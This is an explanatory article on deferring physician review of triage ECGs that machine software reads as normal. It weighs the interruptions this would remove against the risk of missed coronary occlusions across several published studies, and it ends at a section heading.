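# Letting triage electrocardiograms that the computer reads as normal wait for physician review

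## What does it mean to let a computer-normal ECG wait?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Emergency departments record one from many patients soon after arrival, before a physician has seen them, mainly to find the few who are having a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Software in the machine prints an interpretation on the ECG, such as "normal ECG". In many departments, a physician must still look at every ECG within minutes, which usually means interrupting other work. Some emergency physicians and researchers propose letting ECGs that the software reads as normal wait until a physician comes to evaluate the patient.

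### From arrival to the physician's desk

A triage ECG is one that staff record when a patient arrives, following a nursing protocol. *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage Patients* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocol at a large academic hospital in Massachusetts. It covers adults with chest pain, pressure or tightness, weakness, unusual fatigue, palpitations, fainting or shortness of breath. Nausea, or pain in the jaw, upper back or upper abdomen, can also qualify a patient, because heart attacks sometimes cause these symptoms. Most patients who meet these broad criteria are not having a heart attack.

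A technician or nurse attaches the electrodes and records ten seconds of signal to produce a 12-lead ECG, which shows the same heartbeats from twelve directions. The printout includes measurements such as the heart rate, statements about the rhythm and the shape of the waves, and an overall classification. These are all considered "unconfirmed" until a physician edits them, according to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Statement of Validation and Accuracy* (2007), which documents the software on the Massachusetts hospital's machines.

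Someone then has to find a physician to read the ECG. Villarroel, Houghton and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs*, measured how long this takes, because it occupies the technician as well as the physician. The physician interrupts another task to check the tracing for a heart attack, often without having met the patient, as *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* points out. This is done quickly because the American Heart Association recommends that a physician read the ECG within ten minutes of the patient's arrival. REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*, a commentary for emergency physicians, sets that recommendation against the wish for fewer interruptions.

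If the tracing shows a heart attack, the physician starts emergency treatment. Otherwise, the tracing goes into the chart and the patient waits for an ordinary evaluation. The treating physician reads the tracing when the patient's turn comes, and a cardiologist later enters the official interpretation in the medical record. Up to three physicians can therefore read the same triage ECG, at very different times.

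Deferral removes the first look and leaves the other two. Core EM, a teaching site for emergency medicine, says staff can either file the normal tracing in the chart or hold it until the physician is changing tasks. In the British pilot study *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal*, Tabner, Jones and colleagues likewise ask only whether review can wait until the patient's assessment. Neither source suggests skipping physician review altogether.

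The idea in this form comes from Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*. They worried that frequent interruptions lead to errors, and suggested immediate review only for tracings that the computer classifies as abnormal.

### What the patient in the waiting room could lose

The coronary arteries supply the heart muscle with blood. When a clot blocks one of them, the muscle beyond it begins to die, and the treatment is to reopen the artery. In emergency catheterization, a cardiologist threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, injects dye to find the blockage on X-ray, and usually opens it with a balloon and a stent. Minutes of delay matter, though how much varies. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician’s Guide* (2019) cites a German study of patients whose hearts were already failing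 to maintain the circulation, which found that every ten minutes of delay led to about 3.3 additional deaths per hundred patients treated. People that ill seldom sit in a waiting room with a normal-looking ECG, so the figure is better taken as an upper estimate of the harm from waiting than as a typical one.

A case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog is closer to this situation. A 30-year-old man came in with severe chest pain, and the software read his ECG as normal. The emergency physician found the tracing alarming and ordered another, which showed an obvious heart attack 15 minutes after the first. One of his coronary arteries was completely blocked. According to the blog, he might have waited for hours if staff at a busy triage desk had trusted the computer. This is conjecture, since a nurse could have hurried him through on his symptoms alone. But the early look did help, because the first tracing,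 though it didn't settle the diagnosis, made the physician suspicious enough to order the second.

The physician looks mainly at one short stretch of the tracing, the ST segment. Each heartbeat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike (the QRS complex) as the main pumping chambers activate, and a broader T wave as they recover. The ST segment lies between the spike and the T wave. It normally runs near the baseline, but an acutely blocked artery can raise it in the leads that face the injured muscle.

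An ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI, is a heart attack in which that upward shift reaches a set threshold. One conventional threshold is 1 millimetre on the ECG paper (100 microvolts) in two neighbouring leads; a stricter one requires 2 millimetres in some of the chest leads. No threshold cleanly separates sick people from healthy ones. GE Healthcare cites a survey of 6,014 healthy men in the US Air Force, 91 percent of whom had 1 to 3 millimetres of elevation in at least one chest lead. ECG readers therefore also consider the shape of the segment and look for a matching depression in the leads on the opposite side.

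Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack from an acutely blocked or nearly blocked coronary artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025) uses a working definition that requires a heart attack with a rising or falling troponin level, a responsible artery that cardiologists found and treated, and absent or reduced blood flow in that artery. If flow was normal or unrecorded, a very high troponin peak or a newly weakened patch of heart wall could meet the last requirement instead.

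Much of the disagreement over deferral arises because STEMI is defined by the tracing and OMI by the state of the artery. Barring a measurement error, software that measures ST elevation will rarely print "normal" on a tracing that meets the STEMI criteria, but it can print "normal" for a patient with a blocked artery.

A blood test can also miss such a patient early on. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle into the blood, and physicians use a rise in it to help diagnose a heart attack. The rise takes time to show, so a sample drawn soon after the pain begins can be normal even though an artery is blocked. *ECG Cases 1* (McLaren, 2019) presents seven patients with chest pain, computer-normal ECGs and acute ischemia (heart muscle short of blood). Two of them had a negative first troponin, one after an hour of pain and the other after thirty minutes. Both had a completely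 blocked artery, and their troponin later peaked at 50,000 and 8,000. In three of the others, the test came back positive an hour into the visit and led to a repeat ECG. Troponin is therefore a useful second check, but it is slow and can miss a blocked artery in the early period, when reopening it would save the most heart muscle.

### How the software arrives at "normal"

The programs in most ECG machines are rule-based. They measure the signal, then apply if-then criteria written by people. GE Healthcare's guide to its 12SL program sets out the rules in full. The program first finds each beat in the ten seconds of signal and lines up those of the same shape. From these it builds one representative beat per lead, using the median, or middle, voltage at every instant because it is less affected by stray noise than the average. If five beats measure 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 at some instant, the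 average is 26 and the median is 10.

The program marks where each wave starts and stops on that representative beat. It measures the ST segment's height at its beginning and at two later points, relative to the voltage just before the QRS spike. It then applies the criteria. Each one that a tracing meets adds a statement to the printout, and most statements are graded normal, otherwise normal, borderline or abnormal. The most severe grade becomes the label for the whole ECG.

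| Printed words | A typical way to earn them | Under deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | Regular rhythm at 60–100 beats a minute, and no statement of a higher grade | Waits |
| Otherwise normal ECG | Slow but regular rhythm, 45–59 beats a minute | Waits in some versions of the proposal |
| Nonspecific ST abnormality | ST segment starts more than 50 microvolts below the baseline, and stays below it, in two leads | Immediate review |
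| ST elevation, consider inferior injury or acute infarct | ST segment more than 100 microvolts above the baseline in a lead facing the underside of the heart, plus a further sign such as depression elsewhere | Immediate review |

The program thus labels an ECG "normal" when no rule for a more serious label has fired. Litell, Meyers and Smith, in an objection to the 2017 proposal that McLaren quotes, wanted the machines to print "No abnormalities detected" instead, which is closer to what the program has established. Only the most serious statement determines the label, so minor findings do not add up. A slow rhythm with frequent extra beats can therefore get the same "otherwise normal" label as a slow rhythm alone.

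The label also depends on how the machine is configured. 12SL has a screening mode, off by default, that suppresses statements of low urgency or low confidence. In one example from the guide, an ECG whose only unusual feature is its electrical axis is labeled abnormal with the mode off and normal with it on. The suppressed statements include "possible inferior infarct" and one that lists injury as a possible cause of ST elevation. A department that relied on the word "normal" would want to keep those statements. Other manufacturers use different labels. Mortara Instrument grades tracings as normal, atypical, borderline, abnormal rhythm, abnormal or acute heart attack, and "atypical" does not correspond exactly to "otherwise normal".

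Researchers also differ in which computer readings they count as normal. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* compares four studies that favour deferral. Two accepted only "normal ECG", a third also accepted a normal rhythm with slight irregularity, and the fourth, by Deutsch and colleagues, included everything "otherwise normal".

McLaren writes that such programs overlook the shape of the ST segment and T wave, changes since an earlier tracing, and elevation too slight for the STEMI criteria. This is somewhat too harsh on 12SL, whose rules do examine T waves and accept lower ST elevation when the opposite leads show depression. GE also sells a program that compares a patient's successive ECGs, but it runs on the hospital's central ECG system after the machine has sent the tracing there, so the sheet in the technician's hand reflects a single ten-second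 recording.

### Counting what the label misses

Studies of deferral mostly report negative predictive value (NPV), the share of computer-normal readings in which the condition sought is absent. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. The two can differ widely, as in this invented example of 1,000 triage patients, ten of whom have a blocked artery.

| | Blocked artery | No blocked artery | Total |
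|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-normal | 2 | 398 | 400 |
| Any other reading | 8 | 592 | 600 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The NPV is 398 out of 400, or 99.5 percent. The sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, which means that the software missed one blocked artery in five. The NPV is high largely because blocked arteries are rare here. Labeling patients normal at random would give an NPV of about 99 percent. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had a blocked artery and the software was exactly as good as before, it would miss 20 of them, and the NPV would fall to just under 95 percent. An NPV therefore means little unless we know what kind of patients it came from.

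Calculating sensitivity requires both rows of the table. Deutsch and colleagues collected only the first row, the computer-normal tracings, and say they could not calculate sensitivity. But they also write that the safety of deferral depends on how low the sensitivity for STEMI might be.

Someone also has to decide which patients belong in which column. Studies do this with a reference standard, which is whatever they count as the truth. It may be a cardiologist's reading of the same tracing, an emergency physician's judgement or the patient's eventual outcome. A cardiologist who misses the same faint sign as the computer will mark the computer correct. GE Healthcare's validation statement says that the computer's statements about heart attacks need to be checked against evidence from outside the ECG, such as catheterization or blood tests. It keeps the physician's reading as the standard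 for rhythm and purely descriptive findings.

Judging the software by outcomes has the opposite fault, because it counts heart attacks that immediate review would also have missed. Some heart attacks leave the first ECG looking normal to any reader. The GE Healthcare guide cites 391,208 heart attacks, of which 7.9 percent began this way. For deciding whether review can wait, the misses that matter are those a physician at triage would have caught. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* tries to isolate these by requiring both a proven OMI and an expert who recognised it on the tracing. This is a closer measure of the harm from waiting, but the expert is a single physician unusually skilled at reading ECGs, and an ordinary physician interrupted mid-task might have seen less.

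Finally, the phrase "clinically significant" has carried at least three meanings. The loosest is that a cardiologist's final reading differs from the computer's in a way that seems to matter. Clay Smith (2022), in *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?*, summarises a study that used this meaning. Hughes and colleagues meant that the finding would change the patient's care at triage. The narrowest meaning is that the patient needs urgent treatment, and Deutsch and colleagues looked for such patients by searching the charts for heart attacks and catheterizations. A T wave that a cardiologist calls borderline may count under the first meaning alone. A worrying rhythm that earns the patient a monitored bed counts under the first two. A blocked artery counts only under the third if the cardiologist also misses its signs on the ECG.

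## How many interruptions would waiting remove?

Villarroel and colleagues collected 1,768 triage ECGs at one academic emergency department over four months. The software labeled 33.7 percent "normal", 11.2 percent "otherwise normal" and the other 55.1 percent borderline or abnormal. Technicians needed a median of 2.8 minutes to take an ECG to an attending physician (a fully qualified physician who supervises the trainees) and return to triage. These ECG checks interrupted attending physicians an average of 14.6 times a day.

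Deferring the normal ECGs would therefore remove about 5 interruptions a day (14.6 × 0.337 = 4.9). Deferring the otherwise normal ones as well would raise that to about 6.6. The technicians would save roughly 14 to 18 minutes a day. Because the department never closes, there would be one fewer interruption every four or five hours among all the physicians on duty, which is a small gain if the count is complete.

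### Checking the count

The count of daily interruptions is probably incomplete. It seems to be the number of ECGs the researchers collected divided by the number of days, since 1,768 ECGs over four months (about 121 days) comes to 14.6 a day. Any ECG that never reached the researchers would be missing from the count.

The figure also looks low for the size of the hospital. Deutsch and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, describe what appears to be the same department. It treats more than 130,000 patients a year, about 8,000 of them for chest pain, so about 22 chest pain patients a day should get an ECG. Chest pain accounted for 58 percent of the ECGs in their sample, so the total could be around 38 a day. This is a rough estimate, because the sample contained only normal and otherwise normal readings and patients who arrive by ambulance may bypass triage. Even so,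 it is hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 14.6.

The number of triage ECGs per day varies widely among other hospitals. Hughes and colleagues collected 855 in 16 weeks, or about 8 a day, and the computer read 222 of them as normal. *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram for the detection of ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* (Noll, Alvey and colleagues, 2018) reports 608 in eight days at a large hospital in Detroit, or 76 a day. It does not report how many the computer read as normal, so the last row of the table uses the Massachusetts percentages.

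| Department | Triage ECGs a day | Removed by deferring "normal" | Removed by deferring both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 8 | 2 | not reported |
| Massachusetts, as collected | 14.6 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Massachusetts, estimated from chest-pain visits | 38 | 13 | 17 |
| Detroit, with Massachusetts percentages | 76 | 26 | 34 |

The percentage of ECGs read as normal also varies. Hughes and colleagues found 26 percent, while *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 percent at a large department in northwestern England that used another manufacturer's machine. So a hospital can easily estimate its own gain from a count of its ECGs over a week or two. The published figure of 5 a day is probably a low estimate for a large department.

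### Why there are so many ECGs

Most of the difference between hospitals probably comes from how many patients they see and how broad their triage protocols are. The ten-minute recommendation pushed many hospitals towards nursing protocols, and the federal agency that runs Medicare added pressure by making time to ECG a measure of hospital quality. Adding a symptom to a protocol helps staff find a few heart attacks sooner, but it also leads to ECGs for many patients who aren't having a heart attack.

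In Detroit, fewer than half of the patients with a triage ECG had chest pain, and a third had nausea or vomiting. Nurses could also order an ECG on their own judgement, and 63 patients (11.7 percent) did not meet the hospital's other criteria. For a quarter of the patients, the treating physician never ordered a troponin test, which suggests that the physician did not seriously suspect a heart attack.

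Noll and colleagues set aside 70 ECGs with a very slow or very fast heart rate, since staff might have recorded those for a rhythm problem. Among the other 538 they found no STEMI. Sixteen patients had another kind of heart attack, in which troponin rises but the ECG does not meet the STEMI criteria, and one patient developed the ECG changes of a STEMI later in the visit. Finding no STEMI is not very surprising, because the department diagnoses only about 50 a year. At that rate, one would expect about one in eight days, and roughly a third of eight-day periods would contain none by chance.

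The researchers also estimated that, at $125 per ECG, the hospital charged $54,295 for every STEMI it found. That figure implies about 60 triage ECGs a day. At the 67 a day that they analysed, it would be closer to $61,000. This charge is a reason to record fewer ECGs, but deferral would save almost none of it, because staff would still record every ECG and a physician would still read it.

### How often a check breaks into other work

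Reading ECGs takes very little of a physician's time. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), an observer followed 20 emergency physicians in Los Angeles for one day shift each. The physicians spent a median of 3.8 minutes, or 0.7 percent of the shift, on ECGs. They spent 156 minutes at the computer. If deferral has a real benefit for physicians, it must come from interrupting them less.

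Not every ECG review interrupts other work. The same team counted 211 reviews on these shifts, three quarters of which took less than 30 seconds. The team classed a review as an interruption only if the physician then returned to the earlier task, which happened in 102 cases (48 percent). Two thirds of the interrupted tasks were work in the electronic medical record. Most of the other reviews fell between two tasks, but this definition also excludes arguably the most worrying case, in which a physician breaks off a task for an ECG and forgets to return to it.

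The reviews included ECGs from patients already under a physician's care, so the 48 percent may not hold for triage ECGs alone. By the Massachusetts count, deferral would remove 5 checks a day. If the 48 percent does hold, only 2 or 3 of those would have interrupted another task. By the Detroit count, deferral would prevent about 12 such interruptions a day.

Physicians are poor at estimating these numbers. Eng, Fierro and colleagues (2019), in *Perceived vs. actual distractions in the emergency department*, surveyed physicians at an urban teaching hospital and then sent students to shadow them. Attending physicians guessed that they were interrupted 72 times in a shift, but the students recorded about 3 interruptions. The students surely missed some, since they were also enrolling patients in other studies and recorded only certain kinds of interruption. Still, ECGs were the most common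 kind they recorded for attending physicians, so the complaint that started this debate has a basis even if it exaggerates how often the interruptions happen.

### Do these interruptions harm patients?

Interruptions could plausibly cause errors by disrupting working memory. In an interview for AHRQ PSNet's *Interruptions and distractions in health care*, the researcher Enrico Coiera explains that this disruption may make a person forget what they were about to do, or do it twice. An emergency physician could then forget to order a drug or check a test result.

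The best evidence from real emergency departments concerns prescribing. For *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (2018), Westbrook, Raban and colleagues shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours and recorded every interruption. A pharmacist then checked the physicians' medication orders, and interruptions were associated with more errors. As Patient Safety Solutions explains in *Interruptions in the ED* (2018), these errors included unapproved abbreviations and missing units as well as drugs that were wrong for the patient's condition. Prescribing errors are also only a proxy for harm, because many never reach a patient or have no effect if they do. The study counted interruptions of every kind, and a half-minute look at an ECG may be less disruptive than most.

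Unfinished tasks are another proxy. According to the review *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, people fail to return to the original task after 13 to 18 percent of interruptions. At that rate, 5 interruptions a day would lead to slightly less than one abandoned task, and 26 would lead to three to five. Some of these tasks would be trivial, and a nurse or colleague would catch others. The review also cites a study in which radiology trainees were 12 percent more likely to make a diagnostic error in a report after an interruption. In another cited study, interrupted emergency physicians took longer to reach a diagnosis but were just as accurate.

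Experiments have mostly failed to show that interruptions harm diagnostic reasoning. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that did not find this effect. Soares and colleagues tested ECG reading itself in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*. Thirty-five physicians watched videos that imitated a medical student presenting a complicated patient. The video paused every minute, and they had 15 seconds to judge an ECG, a chest X-ray or a set of laboratory results from an unknown patient at triage. Later they watched other videos without a break and then read a similar set of ECGs with no time limit. They judged 89 percent of the ECGs correctly when switching between tasks and 91 percent when not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

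Interruption did seem to matter for hard ECGs, since physicians who had little confidence in a reading were wrong more often while switching tasks than while reading without interruption. This gives deferral only limited support, because the ECGs that most need a physician's full attention are often ones that the computer would flag, and those would still interrupt physicians. Fewer interruptions for normal ECGs might leave physicians fresher for the difficult ones, but the simulation did not test that.

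It also measured only how well the physicians read the ECGs. The argument for deferral is mostly about the patient the physician was treating when the technician interrupted. The systematic review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* found only one study with direct evidence about errors in physicians' tasks. Evidence of harm to patients was indirect or absent, and the review concludes that nobody has established a causal link.

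Interrupting physicians to read these ECGs may still cause harm. Studies would tend to miss such harm even if it were common, because a drug order forgotten after an ECG check leaves little to connect it with the check, whereas a delayed heart attack diagnosis leaves a chart that someone can review. But the argument that deferral prevents errors relies on an effect that researchers have seen for interruptions in general and have not measured for triage ECGs.

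### Ways to interrupt less and still look at once

Hospitals have other options, and they differ in which part of the burden they remove.

If technicians send ECGs electronically instead of finding a physician, most of the 2.8 minutes disappears for every ECG, including the abnormal ones. An adviser quoted in Relias Media's *Noncompliance with STEMI guidelines problematic in ED claims* suggests sending each one to whichever physician is most available. Physicians are still interrupted if they have to answer the alert immediately. A queue that they check between tasks could remove many interruptions while keeping to the ten-minute limit, at least if several physicians share it. *Push Notifications Reduce Emergency Department Response Times to Prehospital ST-segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* reports faster responses after one system began sending alerts about ambulance ECGs, but the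 outcome was response time, not interruptions, and faster responses could even involve more disruption.

Giving the job to one designated reader spares everyone else the interruptions, though the number of checks stays the same. This works best if the reader has no other demanding work, which is expensive. Noll and colleagues mention that earlier researchers considered putting extra trained staff at the door and judged it too costly. A dedicated ECG technician is cheaper, and *Interventions to reduce emergency department door-to-electrocardiogram times*, a systematic review, found that having one, together with training and changes at triage, got ECGs recorded sooner. A physician still has to read them, however.

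**Recording fewer ECGs** is the only one of these options that reduces the number of checks. If the Detroit nurses had ordered ECGs only for patients who met the hospital's other criteria, they would have recorded about 8 fewer a day. That would remove more interruptions than deferral would, based on the Massachusetts count. But one of the 63 patients who didn't meet the criteria turned out to have a heart attack that was not a STEMI.

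Stricter rules about who needs an immediate ECG would remove more ECGs and miss more heart attacks. Noll and colleagues describe one such rule, developed by Glickman and colleagues, that uses age and symptoms. Its negative predictive value was 99.98 percent, but it missed about 8 percent of STEMIs. Noll and colleagues doubted that it would change much in practice, because staff who fear missing a STEMI would go on recording ECGs anyway. An advantage of deferral is that the software has already checked a waiting ECG for obvious ST elevation, whereas a patient excluded by a strict rule has no ECG until a physician asks for one.

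A hospital could combine deferral with any of these options, for example by trimming its protocol, transmitting the ECGs and letting the normal ones wait. Each change would reduce the benefit of the next. If physicians already read ECGs from a queue between tasks, deferring the normal ones saves a few seconds per ECG and prevents very few interruptions.

### What happened where hospitals changed the rule

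No published study appears to have counted interruptions or errors before and after a hospital began deferring review of normal ECGs. The closest is by Stanley and colleagues, whose hospital went further than deferral and stopped requiring clinicians to review ECGs that the machine read as normal. They measured the time between a patient's ECG and arrival in a unit for people who need same-day treatment but no hospital bed, and compared five days before the change with five days after.

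The average fell from 9.9 hours to 3.4. Each check takes a few minutes at most, so the protocol could not have caused so large a drop just by saving physicians' attention. A missing ECG review might have delayed some transfers by more than a few minutes, but staffing, bed space and the number of patients also change from week to week, and there was no comparison group. The researchers add that a new computer system had made the recorded times less reliable. They suggest the result may reflect fewer interruptions, and say further research would have to measure interruptions.

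Mawri, Michaels and colleagues (2016), in *The Comparison of Physician to Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms on ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction*, studied the opposite change. Until June 2006, triage nurses reviewed the first ECG with the help of the computer's reading. From July 2006, an emergency physician reviewed it within ten minutes. Among 340 patients with STEMI, the median time to alert the catheterization team fell from 19 minutes to 16, and the median time from arrival to the opening of the artery fell from 113 minutes to 85. Most of that 28-minute improvement must have come after the alert, so quicker reading of the ECG can account for only a small part of it. The study tracked treatment times in patients with STEMI, so it doesn't show how many extra interruptions the physicians took on.

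## What turns up when triage ECGs read as normal are checked?

Researchers usually test deferral by having physicians check triage ECGs that the software read as normal. Hughes and colleagues did this in North Carolina over the winter of 2014–15, and Deutsch and colleagues later did it in Massachusetts with ten times as many ECGs. Two other teams checked about a thousand ECGs each. Winters, Dhillon and colleagues (2022) used existing hospital records for *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department*. Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024) collected ECGs as patients arrived at Charles-Le Moyne Hospital, near Montreal, for *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*.

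All four teams concluded that having a physician look at these ECGs immediately would rarely change anything. Tabner and colleagues concluded the opposite after checking 40 such ECGs in a British pilot study. The table also includes a 2025 study by Stanley and colleagues, in which two cardiologists checked readings from a Mindray machine.

| Study | Computer readings checked | What counted as the truth | Cardiologist disagreed | Care changed, or urgent treatment needed |
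|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 "normal" | Cardiologist, then two emergency physicians for the disputed ECGs | 13 (5.9%) | 1, in the view of one of the two physicians |
| Winters and colleagues | 989 "normal" | Catheterization within four hours | 184 (18.6%) | 0 within four hours, 2 later |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 "normal" or "otherwise normal" | Cardiologist, then the diagnosis at discharge | 74 (3.3%) | 0 |
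| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 "normal" | Cardiologist, and what the emergency physician did | 14 (1.3%) | 3 |
| Tabner and colleagues | 40 "normal", no chest pain | Two emergency physicians | No cardiologist took part | 19, in the view of at least one of the two physicians |
| Stanley and colleagues | 153 "normal" | Two cardiologists | 47 (30.7%) by at least one, 9 (5.9%) by both | No patient outcomes |

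The last column counts different things in different rows. Hughes and Tabner asked physicians what they would have done, while Winters, Deutsch and Langlois-Carbonneau looked at what happened to the patients.

### How often cardiologists disagreed

In the four larger studies, cardiologists rejected between 1.3 and 18.6 percent of the computer's normal readings. Differences in software can't explain all of this spread, because the Hughes, Deutsch and Langlois-Carbonneau teams all used GE's 12SL and got rates from 1.3 to 5.9 percent. Much of the spread probably comes from the cardiologists' habits, since some write down every slightly flat T wave while others write "normal" unless a finding might matter.

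Winters and colleagues judged 124 of the 184 disagreements in their study clinically insignificant. The other 60, or 6.1 percent of all the normal readings, were potentially significant. Forty-five had changes in the ST segment or T wave, ten had possible ischemia, six had inverted T waves and three had a prolonged QT interval, which can precede a dangerous rhythm. A few ECGs had more than one of these findings. The ten with possible ischemia, about 1 percent of the normal readings, are the most directly relevant to heart attacks.

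Deutsch and colleagues give no comparable figure. At one point they describe their main outcome as a cardiologist's reading of either STEMI or "consider ischemia", but they report results only for STEMI, and there were no cases. Of their 74 disagreements, ten moved an ECG only from "normal" to "otherwise normal", 26 moved one from "normal" to borderline or abnormal, and 35 moved one from "otherwise normal" to borderline or abnormal. The published breakdown does not account for the other three. The 26 were 2.2 percent of the normal readings and the 35 were 3.2 percent of the otherwise normal ones, so "otherwise normal" was only slightly less reliable by this measure.

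Agreement may also be overstated if the cardiologist can see the computer's reading. According to REBEL EM, the physicians who first read the ECGs in the North Carolina study could see it. The Massachusetts cardiologists did not know about the study, but they entered their readings in the ordinary way, which usually means confirming or editing the computer's text. A cardiologist working through a long list of ECGs labeled "normal" could easily miss a subtle abnormality.

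Stanley and colleagues removed that influence by hiding the machine's reading from the cardiologists. Both cardiologists agreed that the ECG was normal in 106 of 153 cases, one agreed in 38, and neither agreed in nine. The published NPV of 94.1 percent counts an ECG as normal if at least one cardiologist did. Requiring both to agree would lower it to 69.3 percent. On average, each cardiologist rejected about 18 percent of the machine's normal readings, close to the rate in the Winters study and far above the rates in the other three. The study also used a different machine, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the printout.

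The same team writes that the ECGs on which the two cardiologists disagreed would not have needed immediate review. It does not describe the nine ECGs that both rejected, which a department would most want to know about.

### What happened to the patients

Most disagreements over a T wave make no difference to the care of waiting patients, so each of the four larger studies also checked whether the disagreements mattered clinically. Hughes and colleagues showed the 13 disputed ECGs to two emergency physicians who did not know the purpose of the study, and asked whether the ECGs would change care at triage. One physician would have given one patient a bed immediately, but the other saw no need. REBEL EM reports that this patient went home and had a normal stress test the next day, so waiting would probably have done no harm.

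The resulting NPV is 221 out of 222, or 99.5 percent. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 97.5 percent, which would mean one relevant finding in every 40 normal readings. The researchers had calculated that they needed 379 normal ECGs with no misses to raise the lower limit above 99 percent.

There were also very few heart attacks to miss. REBEL EM counts five STEMIs among all the triage ECGs in the study, including the abnormal ones. Suppose the software had ignored the tracings and printed "normal" on a random 26 percent of them. The chance that none of the five STEMIs would get that label is 0.74 multiplied by itself five times, or 22 percent. A worthless program would therefore have produced the same clean result for STEMI more than one time in five. (REBEL EM gives the total number of ECGs as 885. The published abstract has 855, which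 fits the stated 26 percent, and the NPV is the same either way.)

Winters and colleagues used treatment as their main outcome. None of their 989 patients had a catheterization within four hours of arrival, though two had cardiac interventions later. The hospital admitted 21 of the 60 patients with potentially significant changes. Six patients had a potassium level above 6.0 milliequivalents per litre, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, but only one of them had a potentially significant change on the ECG. Reading the other five ECGs immediately would probably not have revealed the high potassium either.

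The four-hour limit is a weakness because it counts only patients whose problem staff recognised quickly. If they missed a blocked artery and the patient was catheterized the next morning, that patient would not count. The two later interventions are therefore important to examine. The researchers say that immediate review would not have changed these patients' course in the emergency department.

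Bracey, Meyers and Smith objected to the study in a letter that included an ECG a computer had reportedly read as normal and a patient whose care was delayed because the findings went unrecognised. Holmes, Winters and Bing (2022) replied in *In response to "Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG"* that their original article has a table of every patient who had a catheterization after a normal reading. They accepted that the evidence was limited, but argued that large cohorts were the best evidence available and that these supported not interrupting physicians. They also cited research in which triage ECGs interrupted physicians' other work 74 percent of the time. Observers in Los Angeles recorded 48 percent for ECGs of all kinds.

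The Massachusetts study has the cleanest result, with cardiologists reading none of the 2,275 ECGs as a STEMI. Deutsch and colleagues also found no discharge diagnosis of STEMI or acute coronary syndrome, the umbrella term for heart attacks and the unstable chest pain that can precede them. They report a lower confidence limit of 99.6 percent for the NPV, but an exact calculation gives about 99.8. If the true share of missed STEMIs were *p*, the chance of finding none in 2,275 readings would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 2,275. This falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is 0.16 percent, so the data are compatible with a miss rate as high as about one in 600.

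This limit accounts only for chance, not for differences between these patients and those elsewhere. These patients were young for people with a suspected heart attack. Their median age was 47, a quarter were 33 or younger, and 98.6 percent went home without admission. This is partly appropriate, since deferral would apply only to patients with normal readings, who tend to be healthier. But a hospital with older patients, or one that records triage ECGs only for typical chest pain, should expect more heart attacks among its normal readings.

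The researchers could also have missed a heart attack. They did not follow patients after the visit, so someone who went home and had a heart attack diagnosed elsewhere the next day would count as healthy. Nine patients left before a physician saw them. Eight of the patients whose ECGs the cardiologist and the computer read differently appear to have had no usable discharge diagnosis.

The collection method might also have missed some of the most important ECGs. A technician showed each one to a physician, went back to triage, printed a second copy and put it in a box for the researchers. A technician who had just helped rush a patient to a treatment room could well have forgotten the copy. This is speculation, though the number of ECGs collected at what appears to be the same department did look low.

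Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues recorded what the emergency physician thought of each ECG at the time and did about it, which the other three teams had to infer. The physicians agreed with the computer on 1,028 of the 1,051 ECGs (97.8 percent). Care changed in a relevant way for three patients. Two went urgently for catheterization, and one went urgently to the resuscitation area and had a coronary angiogram the next day. That is one patient in 350, with a confidence interval from roughly one in 1,000 to one in 125.

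The Canadian study found three such patients in 1,051 and the Massachusetts study found none in 2,275, a difference that chance doesn't explain very well. If three such patients were spread at random among the 3,326 in both studies, all three would be in the Canadian group only about 3 percent of the time. This comparison deserves some suspicion because it was chosen after seeing the results and rests on only three patients. Still, it's plausible that the Canadian patients were sicker or that the Massachusetts study missed someone. For a hospital considering deferral, the Canadian figure is the more cautious one to plan with, and it comes from a record of what physicians did.

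No ECG had to wait in either study. The Massachusetts technicians showed every ECG to an attending physician immediately, and the Canadian design depended on physicians' readings in real time. Researchers can therefore use these cohorts to count the patients who had a problem to find, but not to measure how much a delay would have harmed them. Accounts of actual delays come from individual cases. In one case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, nobody showed a woman's triage ECG to a physician, and she went into cardiac arrest while still in triage. One of her main coronary arteries was completely blocked. Staff resuscitated her, and she recovered without brain damage.

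### The cardiologist's reading or the patient's outcome?

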